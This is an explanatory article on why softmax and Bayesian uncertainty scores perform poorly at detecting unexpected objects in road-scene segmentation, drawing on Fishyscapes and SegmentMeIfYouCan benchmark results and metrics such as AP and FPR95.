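# Why softmax and Bayesian uncertainty scores miss unexpected objects on the road

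## What are softmax and Bayesian uncertainty scores, and how are they tested on road scenes?

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list of classes. A driving system uses it to map where the road ends and where the cars and people are in the camera picture. Much of the research uses Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street scenes from European cities, and its standard list of 19 classes. Eight are for people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), and eleven are for the surroundings (road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light and traffic sign). A dog or a lost tyre fits none of them. Researchers call such an object an anomaly, and they study whether the output of a network trained on the 19 classes can be used to detect it.

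### Why a dog must become something else

For each pixel the network computes 19 numbers, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{19}$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{z_k}}$$

The softmax outputs are all positive and add up to one, and the pixel takes the label of the class with the highest probability. There is no twentieth output for "none of these". If the pixel shows a dog, softmax still divides all the probability among road, car, person and the other classes, so the pixel gets one of those labels.

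Weak evidence for every class does not by itself lower softmax confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of −8, −9 and −10. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) opens with a street scene in which a strong segmentation network labels a tiger "person" with high confidence.

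An engineer can add an extra output for unknown things, but training it requires examples of the unexpected. Without them, the engineer can only hope that when the label is wrong, the probabilities behind it will show uncertainty.

### The four scores

An anomaly score is a number per pixel, higher where the method holds an anomaly more likely. The simplest one takes the probability of the winning class, known as the maximum softmax probability, and subtracts it from one:

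$$s = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

Softmax entropy uses all the probabilities instead of the largest alone:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of log 19, about 2.94, when all classes are equally likely. It can disagree with the score based on the top class's probability. For example, if the top class has probability 0.5 at two pixels, that score is 0.5 for both. But if one other class has the remaining 0.5 at the first pixel, while the other 18 classes share it equally at the second, the entropies are 0.69 and 2.14.

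Both scores need only one network and one pass over the image. The other two need several predictions for each pixel, and there are two common ways to get them.

Monte Carlo dropout gets multiple predictions from one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and argued theoretically that this approximates Bayesian inference. Each pass over an image then uses a different random subset of units and returns somewhat different probabilities, so $T$ passes give $T$ samples. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over the weights that are plausible given the training data, instead of the single setting an ordinary network keeps, and each random pass draws from an approximation to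 that distribution. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used 50 passes per image and warned that this often makes a network with dropout throughout 50 times slower.

A deep ensemble gets its samples from several networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained networks of the same design on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and averaged their probabilities. They recommended five networks as a default. They presented the method as a non-Bayesian alternative to dropout, but the benchmarks classify it as Bayesian model uncertainty, and the scores are calculated from the samples in the same way for both methods.

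Write $p^{(t)}$ for the probabilities from sample $t$, whether a dropout pass or an ensemble member, and $\bar p$ for their average. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c, \qquad \bar p_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_c^{(t)}$$

Mutual information subtracts from this the average entropy of the single predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p^{(t)}\big)$$

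This last score comes from active learning, the problem of choosing which example a person should label next. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) recommends the input on whose outcome the plausible parameter settings disagree most. As *BatchBALD* (2019), a later paper on the same method, explains, mutual information is high only when the first term is high and the second low. In other words, the average is undecided although each sample on its own is decided. (A reader who looks the formula up in the benchmark papers will find a misprint. Blum and colleagues, and after them Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, print the second term with the wrong sign, which would add the average entropy. Both describe the score as mutual information, so the slip probably lies in the typesetting.)

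A toy case with two classes and two ensemble members shows how the four scores come apart. The single-network scores use the first member.

| Predictions of the two members | One minus maximum probability | Softmax entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One gives 99/1, the other 1/99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Both give 99/1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

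People build ensembles for the case in the middle row, where comparing the members gives a warning that a single network would not. In the bottom row, both members give 99% to "road" and all four scores stay close to zero, which is a problem if the pixel belongs to a dog.

The terms used with these scores in computer vision, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, come from Kendall and Gal. Aleatoric uncertainty captures noise in the observations, such as sensor noise or motion blur, and collecting more data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model produced the data, and enough data removes it. In their street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty rose along object boundaries and for distant objects, while epistemic uncertainty rose at pixels that were visually difficult. In the benchmarks, mutual information estimates the epistemic part, the average entropy of the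 individual predictions corresponds to the aleatoric part, and predictive entropy is the total. Kendall and Gal used slightly different measures, with a learned noise term on the logits for the aleatoric part and the variance of the logits across dropout passes for the epistemic part.

### Where the hope came from

The case for using these scores on unfamiliar objects began with tests on small images. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs), then tested them on a mix of familiar images and out-of-distribution ones, which come from a different kind of data than the training set. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher maximum softmax probability than a randomly chosen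 out-of-distribution one. This was 95% for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes and 85% for digits against printed letters, where guessing gives 50%.

The raw probabilities were still misleading. The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But it gave most real digits a higher confidence, and detection depends on how the scores rank. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still calls its score a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

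Distrust of softmax motivated the Bayesian work. Gal and Ghahramani argued that people wrongly read the softmax output as confidence. As they rotated an image of the digit 1 step by step, their network classified it as a 1, then a 5, then a 7. For the images classified as a 5, the softmax values varied so widely across 100 dropout passes that the answer could not be trusted. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested unseen classes directly by training on digits and testing on letters. Predictive entropy on the letters grew much faster with the number of ensemble members than with the number of dropout passes, and dropout still gave some letters near-certain labels. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. This was a small early sign that agreement depends on resemblance to a known class. They also tested larger images, training on the dog photographs in ImageNet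 and testing on the rest of the collection.

Kendall and Gal ran the test closest to road scenes. They trained a segmentation network on the 367 training images of CamVid, a street-scene dataset with 11 classes, and ran it on photographs of indoor rooms. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold, from 1.36 to 11.8 (in thousandths). It had also fallen steadily as they trained on a quarter, a half and then all of the training images, as the definition predicts. They concluded that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations they have never seen, and that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise on such input. However, the aleatoric entropy in their own table more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

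This result comes from a real segmentation network, but it covers an easy version of the problem. A living room differs from a street across the whole image, and the figures are averages over whole test sets, whereas a tyre on the road is a small patch in an otherwise familiar scene. Blum and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019 and found that work on detecting unfamiliar input had been limited to image classification on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. One earlier study had evaluated dropout for segmentation, but it looked at mislabelled pixels in ordinary images. It was still unknown whether the scores would pick out a strange object in a street, and the two benchmarks were designed to test this.

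### How the benchmarks test a score

A network's true uncertainty at a pixel is unknown, so Blum and colleagues evaluate scores with a proxy task from Hendrycks and Gimpel. People label the anomalous pixels, and the test measures how well a single threshold for the whole dataset separates them from the rest, with pixels that score above it flagged as anomalies. The evaluation excludes pixels labelled "void", which fit no class but are not of interest, such as mountains in the background. Because every image shares the same threshold, a score that ranks pixels well within each image can still fail if its general level varies between images.

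Blum and colleagues point out that a detector could pass this proxy test by learning to recognise the test objects, without estimating uncertainty at all. They therefore keep most of the test data hidden and run every submitted method on a further dataset, with new objects from the web every three months. In a side test, they used a different proxy, the detection of mislabelled pixels, but cautioned that mislabelling reflects a mix of noise, novelty and model uncertainty.

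Both benchmarks rank methods by average precision (AP), which Chan and colleagues call AuPRC. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging a pixel raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. Random scores flag a random sample of pixels, so at every threshold their precision equals the share of all pixels that are anomalous, and so their AP does too.

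The second measure, the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), is the share of normal pixels flagged as anomalous when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. Lower is better, and random scores get 95%. Both benchmarks include it for safety reasons, since a car that must not miss obstacles has to operate at high recall and accept the resulting false alarms.

A more familiar choice is the ROC curve, which plots the share of anomalous pixels detected against the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the area under this curve for their image tests. Because each share is calculated within its own group, the curve doesn't reflect how large the groups are. That did little harm in those tests, where foreign pictures made up between 48% and 80% of the material, but it matters a great deal on the road.

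Suppose an anomaly covers 0.3% of an image's two million counted pixels, or 6,000 pixels. If a score catches 95% of those while flagging 5% of the normal pixels, the area under a ROC curve through that point is about 95%. That is "excellent" on the rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer, though they call the scale debatable. Yet the threshold flags 5,700 anomalous pixels and 99,700 normal ones, so about 19 out of every 20 alarms are false. Precision reflects this, but the ROC curve does not. FPR95 is a point on the ROC curve and has the same weakness, since even 5% of the normal pixels can far outnumber the anomalous ones, so it should be reported with AP.

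Random scores reach an average precision (AP) of 0.3% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the benchmark's set of real photographs. Pixel counts from Chan and colleagues give the same chance level for RoadObstacle21, the part of SegmentMeIfYouCan that covers only the road surface ahead. For RoadAnomaly21, their other dataset, which has large animals and odd vehicles anywhere in the picture, the counts give about 14%. An AP of 15% would therefore be about fifty times the chance level on the first two datasets but barely above it on the third.

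## How did these scores do on Fishyscapes?

Fishyscapes tests a score on real photographs and on street scenes with pasted objects. The real set, FS Lost and Found, has 275 test images of things lying on the road. Blum and colleagues took these from an older road-hazard dataset and relabelled them. That dataset was filmed with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, but in small residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks. For FS Static, the team pasted cut-outs of cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects from a general photo collection into 1,000 Cityscapes images, at random sizes and positions, and added artificial fog to some. FS Web works the same way, with new objects from the web at each update.

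The real objects in FS Lost and Found are much smaller than the objects in FS Static, which has about 45,000 anomalous pixels per image. In the 100 public validation images of FS Lost and Found, an anomalous region covers 0.13% of the image on average, or about 52 by 52 pixels in a 2048 by 1024 frame.

Blum and colleagues applied every method to DeepLabv3+, one of the strongest segmentation networks of the time. For the two softmax scores, they used the published network unchanged. The dropout method, which they call Bayesian DeepLab, needs dropout layers during training, so they trained a separate version that was somewhat less accurate on the 19 known classes. Bayesian DeepLab uses mutual information as its anomaly score. They did not test deep ensembles.

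| Score (AP / FPR95, in %) | FS Lost and Found | FS Static | FS Web, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 / 95.0 | 2.5 / 95.0 | 2.8 / 95.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.8 / 44.8 | 12.9 / 39.8 | 17.8 / 38.1 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 / 44.8 | 15.4 / 39.8 | 23.8 / 37.8 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 9.8 / 38.5 | 48.7 / 15.5 | 54.7 / 15.3 |

The softmax scores are better than guessing. On the real images, maximum softmax probability has six times the AP of random scores and half their false positive rate. But its AP is still only 1.8%, which means that, averaged over all levels of recall, about 98 of every 100 flagged pixels are ordinary road, wall or sky. Its FPR95 of 44.8% is just as bad, with false alarms on nearly half of the normal pixels.

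Entropy has a higher AP than maximum softmax probability on every dataset, but almost exactly the same FPR95. The likely reason is that the two scores differ only where the network is unsure. When one class has nearly all the probability, both scores depend almost entirely on that probability and rank pixels in nearly the same order. Catching 95% of the anomalous pixels requires lowering the threshold into this confident range, where the other 18 probabilities hardly help.

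The team also tried two known ways to improve maximum softmax probability. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before softmax, made little difference. Slightly changing the input image before scoring it required more GPU memory than they had for a network this large. They stopped there because the score was so far behind the other methods.

Dropout did much better than softmax entropy on pasted objects. On FS Static, its AP was about three times as high and its false positive rate was less than half. Its AP was also slightly higher than that of a network trained to recognise Cityscapes' void pixels as a separate class (48.7% against 45.0%), although dropout needs no examples of unusual things. The results on FS Web were similar. On the real photographs, dropout still had the higher AP, but 9.8% is far from usable, and its FPR95 was only about six points better than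 that of softmax.

### What the false alarms amount to in one frame

Chan and colleagues later ran the same kinds of scores on the FS Lost and Found validation images and published the pixel counts needed to convert the percentages into numbers of pixels. Their softmax score, from a newer version of DeepLabv3+, had an AP of 5.6% and an FPR95 of 40.5%. In these images, 0.23% of the pixels are anomalous and 81.13% are normal, and the evaluation ignores the rest.

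On average, about 4,800 of the 2,097,152 pixels in a 2048 by 1024 frame belong to an anomaly and about 1,701,000 are normal. The threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, or about 4,600, also flags 40.5% of the normal ones. That is about 689,000 pixels, a third of the frame. There are about 150 false positives for every true one, so the precision is about 0.7%.

These are averages over the dataset, so some frames will be better and others worse. Still, the scores are very far from being useful detectors. For half of the flagged pixels to be correct at 95% recall, FPR95 would have to be about 0.27%.

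In the same re-run, dropout had a higher AP than softmax, 14.4%, but a worse FPR95 of 47.8%, or about 813,000 false pixels in the example frame. The softmax and dropout scores came from different versions of the network, so the comparison is rough. An engineer could raise the threshold and accept missing more of each object, but with an AP of 14.4%, about six in seven flagged pixels would still be false on average. Chan and colleagues also ran the deep ensemble that the original benchmark had left out. Its AP was 0.3% and its FPR95 was 90.4%, about what random numbers achieve.

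### Why the pasted objects were easier

Blum and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between FS Lost and Found and the other datasets. First, many of the real images in FS Lost and Found contain only very small objects, so random scores get an AP of 0.3%, compared with 2.5% on FS Static. Second, the scenery is unfamiliar. In their example pictures, false alarms appeared where a street looked different from those in Cityscapes, and DeepLabv3+ often mislabelled ordinary things in the same places. This was clearest with the network trained on void pixels.

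The first reason, rarity, seems enough to explain most of the fall in AP. Precision falls when anomalous pixels become rarer, even if a score separates them from normal ones as well as before. Their share drops from 2.5% in FS Static to 0.3% in the real images, which cuts the ratio of anomalous to normal pixels by a factor of about 8.5. Applying that factor to the FS Static results predicts an AP on the real images of about 1.7% for maximum softmax probability, 2.1% for entropy and 10% for dropout. The measured values were 1.8%, 2.9% and 9.8%. The prediction is rough, because it treats AP as a single precision value and the 0.3% is rounded.

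The rarity of the anomalies cannot explain the change in FPR95, which doesn't depend on it. For the softmax scores, FPR95 rose slightly, from 39.8% on pasted objects to 44.8% on real ones, so they were about as poor on both. For dropout, it rose from 15.5% to 38.5%, so dropout separated the real objects from their surroundings much less well than it did the pasted ones.

The same pattern appears in single images. In the workshop version of *Fishyscapes*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues print the AP of individual score maps. The dropout score has an AP between 30% and 80% in five pictures with pasted objects, but 1.2%, 1.2% and 2.4% in three pictures from FS Lost and Found. The team picked these pictures as illustrations, so they are not a fair sample. By 2021 the team had also reported cases in the real images where Bayesian DeepLab or softmax entropy did not detect a small object at all.

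A third possible reason that uncertainty methods do better on FS Static is that the overlay itself is easier to detect, as Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*. A pasted object can have edges, lighting or colours that don't match the street, and a score might react to that mismatch instead of to the sofa or the cow. If so, the good dropout results on pasted objects would partly be an artefact of the pasting.

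The successive versions of FS Web provide a partial test of whether scores depended on flaws in how the objects were blended into the images. Between March and June 2019 the team improved the blending by matching the objects' colours to the street and adding motion blur. The AP of one competing method, which estimates how unusual the network's internal features are, fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The team concluded that methods of this type had been detecting blending artefacts. Dropout rose slightly, from 52.1% to 54.7%, and maximum softmax probability did not change, so neither seems to have relied on the flaws that the team fixed.

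But on the October 2020 version, dropout's AP fell to 35.8% and its FPR95 rose ten points to 25.7%, while entropy had an AP of 16.6% and an FPR95 of 39.8%. Since January 2020 the team had also been pasting in cars, people and other known objects, so that a method could no longer succeed by detecting pasting. This made anomalous pixels rarer, which lowers AP for every method. It doesn't explain the rise in dropout's FPR95, because the pasted cars and people probably cover only a few percent of the normal pixels. Either the new objects were harder or dropout had benefited from some trace of the pasting, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

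### The conclusions of 2021 and the leaderboard since

In both 2019 and 2021, the Fishyscapes team concluded that the softmax output of a standard classifier is a bad indicator of anomalies, and it found no method accurate enough for safety-critical use. In 2019 it judged that training on examples of unusual objects worked about as well as training without them on most of the datasets. But by 2021, with stronger entries on the leaderboard, the best method on every dataset used such examples and was at least 38% better than any method that did not. The team still found dropout competitive with some of the detectors trained on such examples, but not with those designed specifically for anomalies.

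The figures for the scores themselves stayed the same on the two fixed datasets. The leaderboard of November 2020, as Di Biase and colleagues print it, has the 2019 values for entropy and Bayesian DeepLab on FS Lost and Found and FS Static, and only the FS Web column is new. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021) and *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) repeat the same values. (The second gives dropout's FPR95 on FS Static as 15.05% instead of 15.50%, evidently a slip.)

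Other methods soon did better. Di Biase and colleagues' own entry, SynBoost, reached an AP of 43.2% and an FPR95 of 15.8% on FS Lost and Found, against 2.9% and 44.8% for entropy. SynBoost generates a new street picture from the segmentation network's predicted labels and trains a second network to find where that picture differs from the photograph. If the segmentation network has labelled a tyre as road, the generated picture shows road where the photograph shows a tyre, and the second network can detect the difference.

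SynBoost also uses softmax uncertainty, and its results show that the scores contain some useful information even though they fail alone. The second network receives three extra maps: softmax entropy, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and a measure of how different the two pictures look. On the validation images of FS Lost and Found, the full system averaged 55% AP over five training runs, compared with 39% without the maps. On FS Static, removing the maps lowered AP from 62% to 38%. Not all of this gain is due to softmax, since the third map compares pictures. Taking a weighted average of the second network's output and the same maps also reduced false alarms, lowering FPR95 on FS Lost and Found from 66% to 40%. Di Biase and colleagues argue that the second network tends to be overconfident too, and that the cruder scores correct for some of this.

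Scores on FS Lost and Found have continued to improve. HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Fishyscapes L F*, a copy of the ranking, lists DenseHybrid with an AP of 43.9% and an FPR95 of 6.2% and FlowEneDet with 50.2% and 5.2%. OpenCodePapers' *anomaly detection on fishyscapes l f* dates the DenseHybrid paper to July 2022. FlowEneDet's AP is about five times that of dropout and seventeen times that of entropy. In the example frame above, an FPR95 of 5.2% would still mean about 88,000 false pixels for 4,600 true ones.

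## How did they do on SegmentMeIfYouCan?

Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan because they thought the existing test images lacked variety. The public validation photographs of Fishyscapes show 12 scenes and 7 kinds of object, all in Germany and in clear weather. The other Fishyscapes datasets rely on pasted objects. Every image in the new benchmark is a real photograph. The team keeps the test labels private, so researchers submit score maps and a server evaluates them.

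The benchmark has two tracks. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 kinds of object that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Most are animals, and others are vehicles such as rickshaws, carriages and jet skis. They can be anywhere in the picture, and the largest covers more than a third of it. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs from Switzerland and Germany, with 31 kinds of object that the team placed on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The evaluation ignores everything except the road and the objects on it. Any object on the road would count as an obstacle in this track, even a familiar one, but the team chose objects that are also anomalies, so a score that detects anomalies can be tested on both tracks.

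### Results for pixels

Chan and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble. For the last two they used mutual information, which measures disagreement between samples rather than predictive entropy. The random scores in the table follow from the pixel counts. In RoadAnomaly21, 13.83% of all pixels are anomalous and 82.17% are normal, compared with 0.12% and 39.08% in RoadObstacle21.

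| Score (AP / FPR95, in %) | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.4 / 95.0 | 0.3 / 95.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 / 69.5 | 3.7 / 50.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 17.7 / 91.1 | 1.1 / 77.2 |

On RoadAnomaly21, softmax and dropout are practically tied, at about twice the AP of random scores. Softmax's AP of 28% is much higher than the 1.8% it got on the real Fishyscapes images, mostly because the anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 are so large. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, softmax also flags 72% of the normal ones. About 18% of the flagged pixels are anomalous, compared with 14.4% if it flagged the entire image.

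The ensemble is close to random on this track. At the same recall, 14.9% of its flagged pixels are correct, half a percentage point better than flagging every pixel.

Softmax and dropout tied overall, and neither handled any kind of object well. Dropout had a somewhat higher AP on the images with only vehicles (35.2% against 30.2%), and softmax had a higher AP on the few images with things like cones and tents (26.1% against 20.1%). On animals, both had an AP of about 25%. Both flagged more than 70% of the normal pixels in the animal and vehicle images.

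On RoadObstacle21 the softmax score does much better, probably partly because false alarms on trees, buildings and distant background don't count here. Its AP is about fifty times the chance level, and a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels wrongly flags 16.6% of road pixels (the FPR95). But there are about 326 road pixels for every obstacle pixel, so that threshold still produces 57 false pixels for each correct one. A later chapter on the same benchmark, *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022), gives the softmax score an area under the ROC curve of 95.5% here, but an AP of only 10.0%.

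On this track, dropout has a quarter of softmax's AP and three times its false positive rate. It also took 19.7 seconds per image on the team's graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for softmax. The ensemble's AP of 1.1% is about four times the chance level but still too low to be of practical use.

The tracks are hard, but some methods do well on them. SynBoost, which compares the photograph with a generated street picture, reached an AP of 56.4% on RoadAnomaly21 and 70.3% on RoadObstacle21. The best entry in the original comparison, which retrains the network on pictures of unrelated objects, reached about 85% on both.

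### What a practitioner would see

AP gives most weight to large objects because they have the most pixels. Small objects matter to a driver too, so the benchmark also scores detection per object.

To do this, the benchmark first turns the scores into flagged regions. It picks the threshold that gives each method its best balance of pixel-level precision and recall, then discards regions smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 or 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21. Both steps help the methods by using information an engineer wouldn't have on the road. The threshold depends on the hidden labels, and the minimum sizes come from the smallest real objects.

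An object counts as found if the flagged regions touching it overlap it by more than a set fraction. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if no more than that fraction of it lies on an anomaly. The component-level F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP), where TP, FN and FP are the numbers of found objects, missed objects and false alarms. The benchmark averages this score over eleven fractions from 0.25 to 0.75.

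A perfect detector would get 100%. The table gives the average F1, together with the counts for a fraction of 0.5.

| Score | RoadAnomaly21: missed of 262 | False alarms | F1 (%) | RoadObstacle21: missed of 388 | False alarms | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 233 | 714 | 5.9 | 326 | 1,503 | 6.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 225 | 1,391 | 4.9 | 375 | 2,784 | 1.0 |
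| Deep ensemble | 233 | 1,511 | 3.4 | 365 | 3,768 | 1.3 |

The softmax score would find 62 of the 388 obstacles on the road and raise between four and five false alarms per image. Dropout would find 13 obstacles and raise more than 200 false alarms for each of them. On RoadAnomaly21, dropout finds 37 objects to softmax's 29, but raises nearly twice as many false alarms.

At this setting, an object counts as missed even if a third of its area is flagged, which might be enough for a braking system. At the most lenient fraction, 0.25, softmax finds 133 of the 388 obstacles, the ensemble 53 and dropout 37. The number of false alarms hardly changes (1,494 instead of 1,503 for softmax), so nearly all the false regions lie mostly or entirely on bare road. Chan and colleagues also looked for objects without a single flagged pixel, and found that the smaller the objects were, the more of them the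 methods overlooked completely.

The threshold was not ideal for every method. On RoadObstacle21, a different threshold would have raised softmax's F1 by 4.1 points, to about 11%, still far below the best entry's 54.2%.

The ensemble has another problem that the table doesn't show. Without the step that discards small regions, it produces 1,528,861 false alarms on the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21, or about 15,000 per image. Softmax produces 713 and dropout 1,391, practically the same as with that step. The area the ensemble flags must consist largely of tiny specks. Its best pixel-level F1 was 27.8%, compared with about 25% for flagging every pixel.

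### Which figures later papers quote

Later papers often list much higher numbers for softmax. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) lists an AP of 40.4% on the anomaly track and 43.4% on the obstacle track, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the same two values. Both papers correctly report these as validation results. They come from the small public validation sets, which have 10 and 30 images. Chan and colleagues published these sets so that researchers could check their code, and they call them unrepresentative of the test data.

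The validation sets would also change the ranking. On the 10 anomaly validation images, dropout has a clearly lower AP than softmax (29.2% against 40.4%), but on the 100 test images they tie. On the 30 obstacle validation images, softmax's AP is almost three times its test value, while dropout has 7.9% and the ensemble 4.7%.

The test figures have also changed a little. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* gives softmax an AP of 10.0% on RoadObstacle21 instead of 15.7%, and dropout 4.9% instead of 3.7%. The gap is smaller, but softmax still has about twice the AP of dropout, and the false positive rates (17.9% for softmax and 50.3% for dropout) are almost unchanged.

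Researchers were still working on these tracks in September 2026, but the three scores are now baselines that new methods are expected to beat. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) report a new best result on the obstacle track in *SAFe*, and describe the prediction uncertainty of convolutional networks as an early approach that later designs replaced. In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) still list maximum softmax probability, dropout and ensembles among the common ways to estimate uncertainty. Their own method scores the road with the confidence of a much larger, more broadly trained model, but they still had to add a depth check to remove false alarms on manhole covers, lane markings and textured asphalt.

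### Where the ranking turns round

Chan and colleagues also ran the scores on two older sets of real photographs. On one of them, the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, the ensemble's AP is 0.3%, which is chance level. At the 0.5 setting, softmax finds one of the set's 165 objects, the ensemble finds three and dropout finds five.

The other is LostAndFound-NoKnown, a set of 1,043 test images from the same older road-hazard dataset. As in RoadObstacle21, only the road is scored. The team removed scenes where the obstacle was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes has classes for both. Random scores would get an AP of about 0.8%. Softmax reached 30.1%, dropout 36.2% and the ensemble 2.9%, with false positive rates of 33.2%, 36.0% and 82.0%, respectively.

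So dropout has a higher AP than softmax on both of these sets, about the same AP on RoadAnomaly21 and a much lower one on RoadObstacle21. The two sets where it leads use the same camera set-up as Cityscapes and show German streets in good weather. Even on those two, its FPR95 is a few points worse than softmax's.

As on Fishyscapes, some of the differences between datasets come only from how rare the obstacles are. RoadObstacle21 has about two and a half times as many normal pixels per obstacle pixel as LostAndFound-NoKnown, which alone would lower the AP of softmax from 30.1% to roughly 14%. The measured value is 15.7%, so softmax performs about as well on both datasets once rarity is accounted for. The same calculation predicts about 18% for dropout, but the measured value is 3.7%, so dropout does much worse on RoadObstacle21 than the rarity of the obstacles can explain.

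The road surface is an obvious possible cause. LostAndFound has little variety in road surface, while RoadObstacle21 includes gravel, bricks, cracks and wet asphalt. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* links dropout's poor result to this variety. Chan and colleagues published the AP for each surface, which allows a rough check.

| Road surface (AP in %) | Images | Softmax | Dropout | Ensemble |
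|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark asphalt with leaves, after rain | 47 | 69.3 | 21.7 | 5.6 |
| Grey asphalt, village and forest | 66 | 43.4 | 11.4 | 17.3 |
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5 | 27.9 | 33.4 |
| Bricks | 39 | 32.7 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 40 | 11.7 | 6.5 | 34.3 |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The chance level differs between surfaces, so it is safer to compare methods on the same surface than to compare one method across surfaces. Dropout scores below softmax on every surface. Unfamiliar surfaces don't seem to fully explain this, because dropout scores only 11.4% on plain grey asphalt, against 43.4% for softmax. The gap is much smaller on gravel, which is rare in Cityscapes.

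Variety does seem to hurt in another way, because all images share one threshold. The average of the seven AP values, weighted by the number of images, is about 29% for softmax, 11% for dropout and 14% for the ensemble. On all the images together, the AP falls to about half of that for softmax, a third for dropout and a thirteenth for the ensemble. Averaging AP values is crude, but a drop from 14% to 1.1% suggests that the general level of the ensemble's scores shifts a lot with the surface. On the cracked road the ensemble has the highest AP of the three, but its F1 there is 0.0%, so it didn't cover any obstacle well enough to count.

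### The benchmark team's reading

Chan and colleagues conclude that methods originally designed for image classification, including maximum softmax probability, do not generalise well to finding anomalies and obstacles in a scene. *OoDIS* (2024), a later benchmark that separates individual anomalous objects, similarly concludes that the other two scores, ensembles and dropout, do well at telling whole datasets apart but are of limited use in anomaly segmentation.

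This is a fair summary of the results, but it doesn't explain why the scores work less well on street scenes than on pictures of a single object. The form of the score can't be the whole problem, since the best entry in the original comparison also uses plain softmax entropy, but on a retrained network.

It also doesn't cover dropout, which Chan and colleagues classed separately as a Bayesian method and ran using a recipe for semantic segmentation. They find it interesting that dropout does better than softmax on one track and worse on the other, but give no reason specific to dropout. For methods that model the statistics of the Cityscapes data, they blame the shift to unfamiliar scenes. That may well apply to dropout too, but the result on grey asphalt suggests something else is involved.

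The ensemble's result is the hardest to interpret. Averaging several networks usually does no harm, but this ensemble scored near chance on two of the four datasets, with thousands of specks per image. The cause could be how members of an ensemble disagree in general or a fault in this particular one. The published list of networks doesn't show which, because it gives the design and accuracy of the different networks used for softmax and dropout but has no entry for the ensemble.

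## Was the comparison fair, and do newer networks change the result?

In the benchmark tables, softmax, dropout and the ensemble ran on networks that differed in design, training data and accuracy. Any of these differences can change a result, so some of the gaps between the scores may come mostly from the networks.

### The networks behind the scores

Researchers usually rate a segmentation network by its mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labellers assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes.

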